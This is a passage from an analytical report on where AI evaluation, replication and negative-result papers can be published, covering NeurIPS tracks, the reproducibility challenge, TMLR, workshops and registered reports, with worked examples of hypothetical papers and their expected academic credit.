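Some safety tests fit these rules badly. A good test of dangerous knowledge might contain material that its makers should not publish, and some testers, such as Gray Swan, keep their questions secret. NeurIPS lets authors keep part of a dataset private, but the public part must be the main contribution. It permits restricted access only when the public good requires it, and authors must then use an established procedure that is quick, open to a large section of the public and guaranteed to last for many years, such as the one PhysioNet runs for medical data. A small team with a test of chemical weapons knowledge may have no such procedure available.

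### The border with the main track

A paper about evaluation could often go to either track. Authors cannot switch tracks after submission, just as they cannot change a main-track paper's type, so a wrong choice can delay a paper by a year. NeurIPS (2026), in its answers to authors' questions, tells them to choose by the paper's main contribution and, if the case is truly ambiguous, by how they would like reviewers to judge the paper.

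A hypothetical paper on language models that do legal work, such as interpreting statutes, could fit either track with almost the same experiments. Its authors can choose E&D if they mainly offer a new set of stress tests, with lawyers assessing the answers, or the main track if they use those tests to support a new model adapted to the law.

NeurIPS also sorts five real papers into tracks. ImageNet, the 2009 database of labelled images, belongs in E&D because its main contribution is the data. A 2023 paper on using a neural network to forecast the weather ten days ahead belongs in the main track as a Use-Inspired paper because it mainly advances a practical use, even though it introduces measures specific to weather. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* belongs in E&D because of its experiments.

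The other two are both theoretical papers on fairness, but NeurIPS places them in different tracks. It assigns the proof by Kleinberg and colleagues to the main track's Negative Results type because it involves no experiments. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) includes an algorithm and relies heavily on theory, so it could reasonably have been submitted to the main track. NeurIPS thinks E&D suits it best because its main contribution is a new definition of fairness, which NeurIPS treats as a metric.

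As a general rule, negative results that are proofs go to the main track and experimental ones go to E&D. The rule is not strict, since one of the two model papers for the main track's Negative Results type, the study of networks that memorised random labels, is mostly experimental. The tracks differ more in their standards, because the main track's type requires a negative result to contradict a popular belief and E&D does not. E&D asks for new insight and thorough experiments, and suggests failures of benchmarks or deployed AI systems as subjects.

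Main-track reviewers may now regard evaluation as outside their track's scope. NeurIPS says the E&D track's wider scope is meant to give a clearer home to some work previously submitted to the main track. If main-track reviewers do become less receptive to evaluation papers, authors should lose little, because both tracks publish in the same proceedings and aim to be equally strict. Authors would lose more if employers began to value E&D papers less than main-track papers.

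### How papers A, B and C fare

Paper A, the null result on training against deception, fits better here than under the Negative Results type, because here it need not overturn a popular belief. But its subject is a training method, and E&D reviewers will look for something about evaluation. Paper A could supply this by examining why the method originally seemed to work. If the method improves results on its inventors' test of deception but not on two others, Paper A shows that the inventors' test was misleading. If the method fails on every test, including the original one, Paper A is mainly about the method and may belong in the main track.

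Paper B gains the most because it is a replication, and the reproducibility type explicitly includes replication studies. Its partial confirmation also helps, because the part that failed to replicate shows reviewers a limit of the earlier evaluation. If everything had replicated, its authors could still argue that the work was significant, since reviewers should value insights into how robust an evaluation is. They would find it harder to argue that the work was original, because most of the examples NeurIPS gives are about exposing failures and limits.

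One welcoming venue can change the earlier calculation of credit. Suppose that B takes four months, that E&D reviewers accept 25% of papers like it, and that sceptical main-track reviewers elsewhere accept 10%. If B goes to E&D first and then, if rejected, to two other conferences, its chance of acceptance is 39% (1 − 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.9), or 9.8 percentage points per month of work. That is slightly more than the 9.6 for a new method and well above the 6.8 for B with sceptical reviewers throughout. This gain depends entirely on E&D reviewers following their instructions. In 2026 B could also have gone to the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which became an official NeurIPS track that year and accepted 16 papers (Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, *MLRC 2026*, 2026).

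Paper C, the report on a newly released model, has never fit the track, even though the track has "evaluations" in its name. In 2021 the founders invited analyses of existing systems on new datasets, whereas C tests a new system on existing datasets. In 2026 NeurIPS wrote that it wanted a better understanding of how evaluative claims are made and supported, rather than results showing that one model outperforms another, and a plain list of scores does not provide that understanding.

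C would fit better if it showed how its scores change with different settings, which would also distinguish it from a ranking. The schedule would still be a problem, because in 2026 the track had one deadline, on the main track's timetable, and an official in a hurry would again have to rely on a preprint. In 2021 the founders had set two deadlines, in June and August, so that authors could submit almost continuously.

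## The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge and the journal TMLR

The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) began collecting reports from researchers who repeat other people's experiments in 2018, years before NeurIPS added replication to the rules of its evaluations track. Since 2023, the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) has reviewed these reports. TMLR takes submissions at any time and does not require novelty, which removes two of the obstacles that papers A, B and C face at conferences.

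### From course project to conference track

Joelle Pineau, a computer scientist at McGill University, launched the first challenge at ICLR 2018. Participants chose a paper submitted to the conference, tried to reproduce its results and reported what they found. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) explain in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* that the organisers chose ICLR because its submissions were public during review and its calendar suited university courses. Most participants were graduate students who wrote their report as a final class project.

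| Edition | Papers that participants set out to reproduce | Institutions taking part | Reports reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2018 | 123 | 31 | not available |
| ICLR 2019 | 90 | 35 | 26 |
| NeurIPS 2019 | 173 | 73 | 84 |

NeurIPS accepted about 1,420 papers in 2019, and participants in the reproducibility challenge tried to check roughly 12% of them. At least half of the papers they chose never got a report.

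Reviewers picked the best reports from the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge for *ReScience C*, an open journal for reproductions across the computational sciences. The organisers came to think that people needed a bigger reward for work that isn't novel, as they explained when announcing the 2026 track, so they gradually moved the reports to better-known venues. In 2022 and 2023, authors could present them at NeurIPS alongside journal papers. TMLR became the challenge's partner in October 2023, and the challenge held its own one-day conference at Princeton University in August 2025. NeurIPS made the challenge an official track in 2026.

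Soumith Chintala, who founded the widely used machine learning software PyTorch, gave a keynote at Princeton called "Reproducibility Is a Heroic Act: Not Efficient, Not Legal, Not Credited", according to the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2025*.

### The NeurIPS programme of 2019

In 2019 the challenge was part of a NeurIPS programme that also included a code-sharing policy and a checklist for authors.

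Under its code policy, NeurIPS expected but did not require authors to release code for experiments with a new algorithm by the time they submitted the final version. The share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4%. ICML reached 67% in the same year by encouraging authors to share code and promising to consider it in its decisions. Sharing was probably becoming more common anyway, so the increase can't all be attributed to the policy.

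Pineau and colleagues often heard four objections: some data are confidential, some software belongs to a company, some experiments need more computing power than a reviewer has, and everyone who reruns shared code will repeat any mistakes in it. They replied that authors with confidential data can add results on a public dataset, and that other teams had reproduced very large systems, such as Google's language model BERT, within months. They accepted the point about mistakes and saw value in rewriting a program from the description in the paper, which is an argument for replication as well as reproduction.

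The first three objections apply strongly to safety tests, where the questions may be secret, the model private and the computing bill large.

Code also helps only if someone reads it, and reviewers reported looking at it in 2,255 (43%) of the 5,298 cases where it was provided. They said it was useful in 1,315 (25%) of the 5,298. In another 3,881 cases, they wished code had been provided.

The checklist asked authors whether they had described details such as their data, settings and statistics. Only 34% of reviewers found the answers useful. In 36% of submissions, authors marked error bars, which show how much a result varies, as not applicable, although only 9% of submissions were mainly theoretical.

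Pineau and colleagues acknowledge having no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the papers. Submissions with code got higher scores, but careful authors may be more likely both to share code and to write good papers. Pineau and colleagues also left open which rewards would bring more people to the challenge, and suggested testing cash, free conference registration and badges. The organisers have since relied mostly on prestige to attract participants.

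### Student labour

Courses still supply much of the replication work. The best-documented is FACT-AI, a compulsory master's course at the University of Amsterdam on fairness, accountability, confidentiality and transparency in AI. Lucic, Bleeker and colleagues (2021) report in *Reproducibility as a Mechanism for Teaching Fairness, Accountability, Confidentiality, and Transparency* that about 150 students a year spend a month on it full-time. Groups of three or four reimplement the method from a recent paper and rerun its experiments. If the paper's code is already public, the group has to extend the method.

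In the 2020–21 course, the teachers offered students a 5% boost to their final grades for submitting their report to the challenge, and 30 of the 32 groups did. The challenge accepted nine of their reports and 23 in total, so one course produced almost 40% of that edition. Grades are also a form of academic credit, and a small boost was enough to get nearly every group to submit because students already had to write the report for the course.

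The 32 groups put in roughly 100 to 130 person-months, or 11 to 14 for each of the nine accepted reports, whereas the earlier calculations assumed four months for Paper B. Amsterdam could justify this much work because the students were there to learn, and the published reports were a by-product.

Relying on courses also limits which results people check. The teachers choose 10 to 15 papers in advance. Each paper must use at least one public dataset, have experiments that run on a single graphics processor, and be simple enough for a small group to reimplement within the month. Under these conditions, students could retest a safeguard on a small open model, but they couldn't repeat a finding that depends on training a large one. Several groups work on the same paper to reduce the teaching assistants' workload, which is useful for checking that paper's results but leaves other papers unchecked.

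Reviewers rejected reports mainly for covering only a fraction of the original work or offering no new insight. One reviewer complained that a group had failed to reproduce the results and that nobody could tell whether the cause was a different set-up or the group's own errors. Lee raised the same worry about null results, and it applies especially to beginners. The students learned to read papers more sceptically, and one commented that the trustworthiness of research was "apparently not great".

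### What TMLR asks of a paper

TMLR opened for submissions in March 2022. Under its *Acceptance Criteria*, editors should accept a paper if accurate and convincing evidence supports its claims and if it clearly explains findings that would interest some of the journal's readers. The first condition is more important. TMLR deliberately left the words "significant", "impactful" and "novel" out of the criteria.

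When reviewers find that a paper's evidence falls short of its claims, the authors can run more experiments or claim less. Claiming less makes null results easier to publish. If Paper A claimed that its training method does not reduce deception, testing three models would not be enough to establish that. Paper A could instead report that it found no reduction in these three models, and that its test would probably have detected a reduction of ten percentage points or more. This smaller claim would make the paper easier to accept at TMLR, though it would make the paper look less significant at NeurIPS.

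The drawback is that employers can't judge a paper's importance from its acceptance by TMLR, which requires only that the paper be sound and interest some readers. TMLR therefore attaches certifications to some papers after judging them sound. The Featured Certification, for example, marks work that a top conference would probably have chosen for a talk. Reviewers can then decide whether a paper is correct without guessing how important it will be.

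The Reproducibility Certification is for papers whose main purpose is to reproduce published work. Reviewers recommend a paper for it, the handling editor nominates the paper, and an editor-in-chief has to approve. TMLR awarded eight in 2023 and 22 in 2024. These are not exact counts of replications, since TMLR (2026) also gave one to a survey of datasets and benchmarks for robots.

When TMLR opened, it said the certification was for papers that go beyond simple verification and add analyses or experiments that provide new insights. A replication that only confirms the original can therefore appear in TMLR but may not earn the certification. This is a pity, because simple verification is valuable. In the earlier example of 100 safety methods, a second test cut the share of false successes from 36% to about 3% without any new analysis. Plain reruns may now take less human effort, since projects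 such as ICML 2026 Agent Repro's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) invite people to give the work to AI agents.

### The rules of the 2026 track

The official track at NeurIPS comes with several restrictions, which NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* sets out:

- TMLR must accept the paper first, with at most minor revisions, and the decision had to arrive by 30 September 2026. The challenge's committee then checks only whether the paper suits the track.
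- The paper belongs to TMLR's proceedings, not those of NeurIPS.
- Authors present in Sydney only, although NeurIPS is also meeting in Atlanta and Paris this year.
- The study must concern work published in leading machine learning conferences or journals since 2025.

The rule on proceedings matters most for credit. Dataset papers became more valuable to their authors when NeurIPS moved them into its main proceedings in 2022, but NeurIPS has not done the same for reproducibility papers. Under a rule like Technion's, which requires a first-author paper at a top-ranked conference, a TMLR paper with a poster at NeurIPS would probably not count. It could help a student whose university requires a journal article, if TMLR is on the approved list.

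The date restriction keeps the track topical, but it excludes findings that people may have relied on for longer. A replication of *Safetywashing*, a 2024 study of how closely safety scores follow general ability, would be out of scope even if it used this year's models, though TMLR itself could still publish it.

NeurIPS (2026) counts reproducibility among its core tracks, which guarantees one author of each accepted paper a registration place, a benefit they would not otherwise have. NeurIPS also lets authors present TMLR papers through a separate journal track, but only if the paper has one of three other certifications, so a reproducibility label alone doesn't qualify.

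### Sixteen papers, and hardly any on safety

The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge accepted 16 papers for 2026, with decisions due on 7 October and presentations on 10 December. The journal track has 88 papers, 64 of them from TMLR (NeurIPS, 2026). NeurIPS accepted 5,290 main-track papers in 2025, all recent enough to replicate. Even if each of the 16 had covered a different one, they would have covered 0.3% of those papers.

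Going by the titles, none of the 16 papers tests a claim about deception, dangerous abilities or the safeguards on a language model. The closest re-examines a defence meant to protect photographs of people from malicious editing with AI. Four others concern fairness or bias, and four concern interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In two cases, two papers examine the same original work. This closely resembles the Amsterdam course's practice of assigning one paper to several groups, so some of the 16 may well have begun as coursework.

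Safety-related replications also appear elsewhere in TMLR. In August 2025 the journal certified a replication of *Cooperate or Collapse*, a study of whether a society of AI agents can learn to cooperate sustainably (TMLR, 2025). The replication is a fair model for Paper B because it retests a claim about how language models behave. But the original study came out in 2024, so the same replication would fall outside the 2026 track's scope.

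The small number does not show that reviewers are rejecting replications, because the challenge has not said how many papers people submitted. The titles suggest that researchers who study the most serious risks rarely use this route. Some may prefer the new evaluations track, whose papers count as NeurIPS papers.

### What people find when they repeat experiments

The 63.5% success rate in Raff's 2019 replications can't be applied to work on today's language models, because all 255 papers date from 2017 or earlier.

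A more durable finding, reported by Pineau and colleagues, is that Raff succeeded with 85% of papers when the original authors helped him and only 4% when they did not respond. Authors who knew their results were solid may have been readier to help, which would exaggerate the difference. But large replication projects in other sciences did not see a similar improvement when the original authors took part. Pineau and colleagues therefore wonder whether machine learning's problem is more with reporting than with reproduction, meaning that many results are real but the papers leave out what others need to repeat them.

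A failed replication of a safety finding may show only that the paper omitted a setting, like those that reversed rankings in *SafetyRepro*. But correcting the omission depends on the goodwill of the original researchers, who have little to gain from a second test of their work, and some of them work for companies that will not discuss their models.

Other studies found that a result could be repeated and still mislead. Raff and colleagues describe a well-known case from metric learning, where researchers train models to judge how similar two things are. In many papers, researchers had changed several things besides the method they were proposing, including the network's layers and the training procedure, and then compared the whole system with an older one. This made their methods look much better than they were.

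Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach found something similar in recommender systems, which suggest films or products. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), they examined 18 recommendation algorithms based on neural networks from leading conferences and could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Six of those seven often performed worse than properly tuned, simple older methods, such as recommending what similar customers had liked. The seventh beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

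Anyone who had only rerun the code for those seven algorithms would have reported seven successes. It took new experiments to show that the algorithms had been compared against poorly chosen baselines. So TMLR has good reason to ask for more than simple verification, at least for claims that one method is better than another.

*Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, which won an award at this year's challenge, re-examined a popular way of choosing a language model's next word and found it no better than rival methods once all were tuned equally.

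### Reproducibility tracks in search and recommendation

Some neighbouring fields supported replication earlier. In 2008, SIGMOD, a leading database conference, was already checking whether authors' experiments could be repeated, and the vast majority of participating authors found the process helpful.

The European Conference on Information Retrieval (ECIR), which covers search engines and related systems, was inviting reproducibility papers by 2020. Its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* for the 2026 meeting welcomes failed attempts as long as the authors evaluate the process rigorously. They must describe the difficulties they met and what they had to ask the original authors. ECIR does not accept reproductions by the original team.

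ECIR asks reviewers of these papers to consider whether the authors tuned the competing methods properly, which the recommender papers failed to do, and whether the code and data are available at the time of review. Reviewers also consider whether the original paper was central to the field, how obvious the conclusions are and whether the work produced new insights. A careful confirmation of a minor finding would do badly on those last three criteria.

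RecSys, the main conference on recommender systems, narrowed its reproducibility track this year. Mauro and Li (2026), in *First Call for Reproducibility Papers*, invite studies that test earlier work on other datasets, in other domains or against other competitors, along with datasets and software that make later reproductions easier. The track no longer accepts general reflections or papers on methodology, both of which it took in 2025, and methodological papers now go to the main track. This should stop the reproducibility track from filling up with papers that only talk about reproducibility. Raff and colleagues found that many machine learning articles propose ways to make research reproducible without any evidence that they work.

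Raff and colleagues recommended that every major AI conference create a track for research on scientific rigour, and NeurIPS has now partly done so. ECIR goes further in one respect by publishing reproducibility papers in its proceedings, so a committee that counts ECIR papers has no obvious reason to exclude them. ECIR also gives authors a decision in eight weeks. Paper B could be submitted to either conference only if its safety finding concerned search or recommendation, such as whether an AI search assistant misrepresents its sources.

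### Which of the three papers TMLR suits

Paper B most clearly belongs here, because the NeurIPS call welcomes partial replications and TMLR doesn't require surprising results. Whether B is worthwhile for its authors depends on how much others value the journal. Suppose TMLR accepts 80% of careful replications, since authors can usually fix an overstated claim. B takes four months, so a TMLR paper would have to be worth about 48 points, half as much as a main-track paper, for B to match the 9.6 points a month of a new method. B would earn 6.6 points a month if a committee gave a TMLR paper only 33 points, the figure given earlier for a second-tier paper in Hungary, and 12 a month at Nankai's 60.

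The poster in Sydney might raise the value above 48 for some employers. A student can't know this in advance, and the track has existed for one year. B also wouldn't get that poster if the finding it retests came out before 2025.

Paper A would have a better chance at TMLR than at either of the NeurIPS tracks that might take it. The paper has to show that the training method was applied correctly and claim only what three models can support. The novelty of the null result and the fame of the method don't matter much, as long as some readers care about the answer. The paper would qualify for the reproducibility track only if its central purpose were to repeat the inventors' experiment.

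With TMLR, Paper C finally has a peer-reviewed venue whose rules do not count against it. The journal's scope, according to its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, includes accounts of existing techniques that clarify their strengths and weaknesses. A report that applies old tests to a new model can meet that description, particularly if it discusses where the tests fail. Some readers would surely want to know the results. The authors don't have to wait for an annual deadline, and because TMLR reviews papers in the open, an official could read C and the reviewers' doubts about it before the editors decide. However, few people are likely to cite C once the company replaces the model, and its authors would get a publication but not the reproducibility label or the trip to Sydney.

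## Workshops for negative results, and papers accepted before the results are known

TMLR's reviewers do not have to judge whether Paper A, the null result on training against deception, is novel, but they still read it knowing that the method failed. Some workshops deal with this by inviting papers on negative results, and some journals decide whether to publish a paper before anyone has run the experiment.

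### Two workshops that ask for failures

The workshop I Can't Believe It's Not Better (ICBINB) began at NeurIPS in 2020 and had moved to ICLR by 2025. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* (2026), Blaas, DCosta and colleagues list 36 papers for the edition they organised in April 2026.

The organisers of the workshop I Can't Believe It's Not Better (ICBINB) have become more demanding. In 2020, they preferred papers that explained a failure, but would take one without an explanation if the authors showed why the result was of interest. For 2026, they asked for a precisely stated problem, a solution proposed in earlier papers, evidence of how it fell short, and an investigation of why. Authors should ideally find the reason but do not have to. They can also submit a two-page "tiny paper", which only has to describe a challenge and the negative outcome. The suggested topics include failures of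 safety training. Reviewers for the 2025 edition gave a passing score to an AI-written paper about a training technique that didn't deliver the expected gain.

The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP, which covers natural language processing (the branch of AI that deals with text and speech), also started in 2020. Its page in the field's online archive lists 118 items for the first six editions, or about 112 papers if each volume's introduction counts as one item. The yearly number has varied between about 14 and 25 without growing.

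The call for the seventh Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP, planned for October 2026, lists many kinds of useful failure. These include techniques that many practitioners would think reasonable to try, as long as authors offer some explanation of why they failed. The call also lists trivial methods that do suspiciously well on a test, flaws in how people score models, and models that break a policy they were trained to follow. The organisers also planned to let authors nominate the paper that first reported the positive result, so that both sides could discuss it.

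In a paper for the 2025 Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP, Hannah Cyberey, Yangfeng Ji and David Evans found that common measures of bias do not reliably capture the harm that occurs when a language model helps decide who gets something scarce, such as a job interview. For example, suppose a model scores 100 men and 100 women, and the employer interviews the top ten. If the average scores are identical, a measure that compares averages will show no bias. But if the men's scores are more spread out, men will fill most of the top ten places. This is close to a safety question, because an official might approve a model on the basis of its bias score.

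Together the two series publish about 50 papers a year, roughly one for every hundred in the NeurIPS main track. Negative-results workshops in other fields of computing are similarly small. ACM SIGCOMM's *ACM Workshop on Negative Results in Network Measurements (NetNeg)*, held in August 2026, had five papers. Its organisers told authors not to submit failures caused by bugs or misconfiguration, which is a sensible filter if reviewers can tell those failures from the rest.

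### What a workshop paper is worth

ICBINB always gives authors a non-archival option. The Insights workshop publishes its four-page papers in permanent proceedings, and *The Sixth Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP* (2025) gives every paper a permanent identifier. These papers count as publications, but their authors can't publish the same work again elsewhere.

Neither option earns much credit. Workshop papers are short, reviewers accept them more readily, and the rankings that universities use tend to omit them. A workshop paper might at best earn the 7 points that the Hungarian weights give an unranked conference paper, and a committee that follows the rankings strictly would give it nothing.

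Workshops can still give researchers some reason to write up a failure that has already happened, but hardly any to start a study that might fail. Suppose the experiments for Paper A are finished, writing four pages takes half a month, and the chance of acceptance is 70%. An accepted workshop paper earns 7 points, so the expected credit is 4.9 points, or 9.8 per month of writing, about the same as the 9.6 for a new method. If the four months of experiments count as well, the figure drops to 1.1 per month.

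Karl and colleagues note that the online journal *Interesting Negative Results in Natural Language Processing and Machine Learning* had seen little activity in the years before 2024.

### Registered reports, step by step

A registered report is a paper that a journal accepts on the strength of its plan. Center for Open Science's *Registered Reports*, from an American non-profit organisation that promotes the format, describes the process:

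1. The authors submit a Stage 1 manuscript with the introduction, the methods, the planned analysis and any pilot results.
2. Reviewers assess the question and the design, and may ask for changes. A decision takes about nine weeks on average, not counting revisions.
3. If they approve, the journal grants in-principle acceptance, a promise to publish whatever the outcome.
4. The authors run the experiment as planned.
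5. They submit a Stage 2 manuscript that adds the results and discussion. They can include analyses they had not planned, but must label them as exploratory.

At Stage 2 the journal can still reject a paper if the authors departed from the plan without good reason, reported the work unclearly or failed a quality check, but not because the result is dull or unwelcome. The quality checks matter a lot for null results, because authors usually have to include a test that should succeed whether or not their hypothesis is true, to show that the experiment could have detected an effect.

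Studies that use significance tests also need at least a 90% chance of detecting the effect they are looking for, which makes null results more informative. In the earlier case where half of all proposed safety methods worked, a null result would raise the probability that the method is useless to just over 90%, rather than 83%.

Pre-registration is a weaker version of the registered report. Researchers post a time-stamped plan in a public registry before they start, but nobody has to review it and no journal promises to publish the result. Readers can then check whether the researchers later changed their hypothesis or analysis. Over 300 journals have offered registered reports, mostly in psychology, medicine and neighbouring fields.

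### The comparison in psychology

The best evidence that the format changes what people publish comes from psychology, where Scheel and colleagues found positive results in 44% of 71 registered reports and 96% of 152 ordinary papers. They suggest that less publication bias, fewer false positives or both could plausibly explain part of the difference.

Registered reports may have fewer positive results than ordinary papers for reasons other than the choice of riskier ideas. Many early ones were replications, often of findings that people already doubted. But when Scheel and colleagues left out direct replications, the gap was nearly as large, with 50% of the registered reports positive. They also picked the ordinary papers by searching for variants of the phrase "test the hypothesis", and papers that use this phrase may not be typical.

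Some arithmetic helps to separate these explanations. If a share p of the hypotheses is true, and tests detect 90% of true ones and wrongly pass 5% of false ones, the share of positive results is

0.9p + 0.05(1 − p).

This comes to 44% when p is about 46%, which is believable for researchers who test reasonable but uncertain ideas. It cannot exceed 90%, even if every hypothesis is true. To reach 96% honestly, psychologists would have to test almost only true hypotheses, in studies large enough to detect nearly all of them. Few psychology experiments are that large. Safer hypotheses can therefore explain part of the gap, but the ordinary papers almost certainly leave out many failures.

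### The NeurIPS trials of 2020 and 2021

Machine learning researchers have tried the format. After a small trial in computer vision, Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues set up a NeurIPS workshop where reviewers judged papers before they had any results (*The pre-registration experiment*, 2020). PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020) contains 23 finished papers, two of them on robustness, a model's ability to cope with misleading or unusual inputs.

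The second workshop accepted ten proposals. *Pre-registration in a nutshell* (Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, 2021) gives its timetable. Authors submitted five-page proposals by 19 September 2021, presented them in December, and had until 7 May 2022 to submit the results. In the second round of review, reviewers only checked that authors had made a good-faith attempt to carry out their proposals.

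The computer science bibliography dblp lists no later editions of the *NIPS Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*. Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) wrote in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* that the workshops had apparently led to no publications or change in practice. They overlooked the finished papers but were right that practice had not changed. However, the workshops did not show what researchers would do for a substantial reward, because a finished paper counted only as a workshop publication.

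### Why the format did not spread

Part of the reason is that registered reports need two rounds of review, while most AI conferences have one deadline a year, as the AI researcher Odd Erik Gundersen (2021) pointed out. On the 2026 NeurIPS timetable, researchers who submitted a plan in May would hear back in September, submit their results the following May and get a final decision about 16 months after submitting the plan. Journals could avoid this problem, but Gundersen checked the websites of the 20 top-ranked AI journals and found none that offered registered reports. In *Preregistering NLP Research*, van Miltenburg and colleagues (2021) wrote that they knew of no NLP journal that offered them.

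Gundersen rejected several excuses for ignoring registered reports. He noted, for instance, that 81% of the papers in an earlier survey of top conferences were experimental, so AI research is not mainly theoretical. But he accepted that the format doesn't suit exploratory work, or novel ideas that authors want to publish before anyone else does.

The speed of machine learning experiments is another obstacle to reviewing studies before they are run. A clinical trial takes years, so a few weeks of review beforehand add little delay and may prevent an expensive mistake. Many machine learning experiments take days, and the sceptic in the dialogue by Søgaard and colleagues doubts that early feedback is worth the reviewers' time. The defender of pre-registration replies that experiments get more expensive as models grow. That is a good argument for studies that train models, but a weaker one for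 studies that only ask them questions.

The promise is also hard to enforce when experiments are cheap, because researchers can run the whole study, see what works and then register a plan to do it. Søgaard and colleagues warn that this could even worsen publication bias, if researchers explore privately and register only the hypotheses that look safe.

The economist John Horton and co-authors have argued that pre-registration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) draws the opposite conclusion, because cheap reruns let researchers try many set-ups and report the one that worked. Someone who tests 20 independent set-ups with no real effect, at the 5% significance level, has a 64% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95²⁰).

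Vaccaro tested this with anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it. She simulated 2,430 combinations of models, prompts, questions and other choices. Depending on the combination, language models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. At Horton's prices, someone could run them all for $2,430 in about 20 hours. Sharing the final experiment's code would not show which other combinations they had tried first.

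Vaccaro has the better argument about the need for pre-registration, but Horton's side has a point in doubting that it would work, since nobody can tell from a registry what a researcher ran before registering. Vaccaro's proposed form would require authors to state how many prompts and models they tried in pilot tests. This relies on honesty, but anyone hiding pilot tests would have to lie, where previously they could just say nothing.

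Pre-registration may help honest researchers too. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, had machine learning researchers fill in a two-part form for a practice problem, the first part before training a model and the second before testing it. Without the form, several participants might have produced biased estimates of how well their model worked. The framing of a prediction task can, by itself, greatly change how well a model appears to work. In an earlier study of which social media posts spread, researchers could predict with almost 100% accuracy whether a post would get ten reposts, because very few do, but the same model explained only about 35% of the variation in the number of reposts.

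### Proposals for AI safety

Aaron Scher proposed a registry for AI safety experiments in *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, an online post from 2024 or earlier. Researchers would submit their plans to a venue that welcomed null results and, ideally, guaranteed publication. Others could avoid repeating failed work, and automated researchers might one day read thousands of small null results that humans don't have time to read.

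Scher then decided against the idea because he thought the drawbacks were too great. Good reviewers' time might be better spent elsewhere, readers learn almost nothing from an incompetent team's failure, and some work is private. Some safety results are also dangerous to publish, which is rarely a problem in psychology. Registering a plan should not oblige researchers to publish those results, but staying silent after registering could itself reveal something. If a registry left out dangerous topics, the gaps might show people where to look. Scher instead suggested small grants for writing up negative results and public support from well-known researchers.

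Later proposals have gone further. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams called in October 2025 for AI venues to require pre-registration, which they noted none did. They acknowledged that it can lengthen projects and add stress, although researchers who have tried it generally recommend it. In 2026 Vaccaro asked conferences to at least require authors to say whether they had pre-registered and, if not, why. She also wants funders to consider requiring pre-registration. Her proposal covers experiments on how AI agents behave, which include much of the research on deception.

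Individuals can do this without waiting for a rule, as Gringras did with his study of scaffolds. Journals have been slower. In the discussion under *An alignment journal coming soon* (MacKinlay and Riedel, 2026), a reader asked whether the planned journal would accept papers on the basis of their design, and one of the founders called it a low priority. The founder expected the journal's mostly theoretical papers to suffer less from publication bias than psychology does, and thought that no single journal could solve selective reporting by requiring pre-registration, because authors would publish elsewhere.

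That last objection applies only if the format is mandatory. If it is optional, authors have a reason to choose a journal that guarantees publication, particularly if they expect a null result.

### Paper A under each format

Paper A could go to ICBINB almost as it stands, as a tiny paper. The four-page version would need some investigation of why the training method failed, much like the failure analysis that NeurIPS requires for its Negative Results type. ICBINB is a good first step because its non-archival option would let the authors collect comments and then send a fuller paper to TMLR. The Insights workshop would suit them better if they wanted a quick, citable publication and did not plan to do more.

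They would have to choose a registered report before running the experiment. Their plan could include reproducing the inventors' original improvement as the quality check. The 90% requirement would be fairly cheap to meet. Suppose a model gives deceptive answers to 30% of questions, and the authors want to detect a fall to 20%. At the usual 5% error rate, the number of answers they need from each version of the model is about

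(1.96 + 1.28)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.1² ≈ 390.

A few hundred answers cost very little. But results can also vary between training runs, and asking more questions doesn't reduce that variation, so the authors should plan several training runs per model.

If a top conference accepted plans, Paper A would become a much safer project. Suppose it takes one month to write the plan and three to do the rest, and reviewers accept 25% of plans. A rejection would then waste one month of work instead of four. With a single submission, the authors would spend 1.75 months on average and expect 25 points, or 14.3 a month, compared with 6.3 a month if they submitted the finished paper once. This ignores the months spent waiting for reviewers, and assumes that they don't favour plans that promise an exciting success.

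No top AI conference is known to accept papers before the results are in. Some journals do, including *PeerJ Computer Science* and *Royal Society Open Science*, which are respectable but count for little in machine learning. Paper A would take about eight months to appear, allowing nine weeks for the first review, three or four months for experiments, and time for a second review. The three models might be out of date by then.

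## The proposal for a conference track of refutations and critiques

When a replication contradicts a published paper, readers of the original may never find out. Journals have permanent editors who can print a correction or retract an article years later, but conference organisers change every year. In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) propose such a track as a remedy that would also give critics academic credit.

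### What happens when a published paper is wrong

According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the largest machine learning conferences have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper after acceptance and no way to attach a correction to it. Authors can withdraw a paper, but nobody can make them, and they rarely do, even after admitting a mistake.

Critics have several options, none of them good. ICLR lets people comment publicly on the site that hosts its reviews, but few readers see the comments and no independent expert checks them. A critic can post a preprint or a blog post, which carries less authority than the reviewed paper. Smaller peer-reviewed venues carry more authority but have fewer readers. The online journal Distill published a critique of a well-known paper on why image classifiers are easy to fool, and the critique has 2% as many citations as the original.

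Some criticism is never published as a paper. One researcher found that a new algorithm for training networks had seemed better than the standard one because its inventors had tuned the standard one badly. The researcher posted this on Twitter but never wrote a paper about it, believing that the field would not value one. A paper on representing documents as numbers has nearly 14,000 citations, although one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible. Readers have to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet.

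### The dispute over invented references

Whether a reference exists is easier to settle than whether an experiment is flawed, so if conferences do little about invented references, they are unlikely to do much about a badly tuned baseline.

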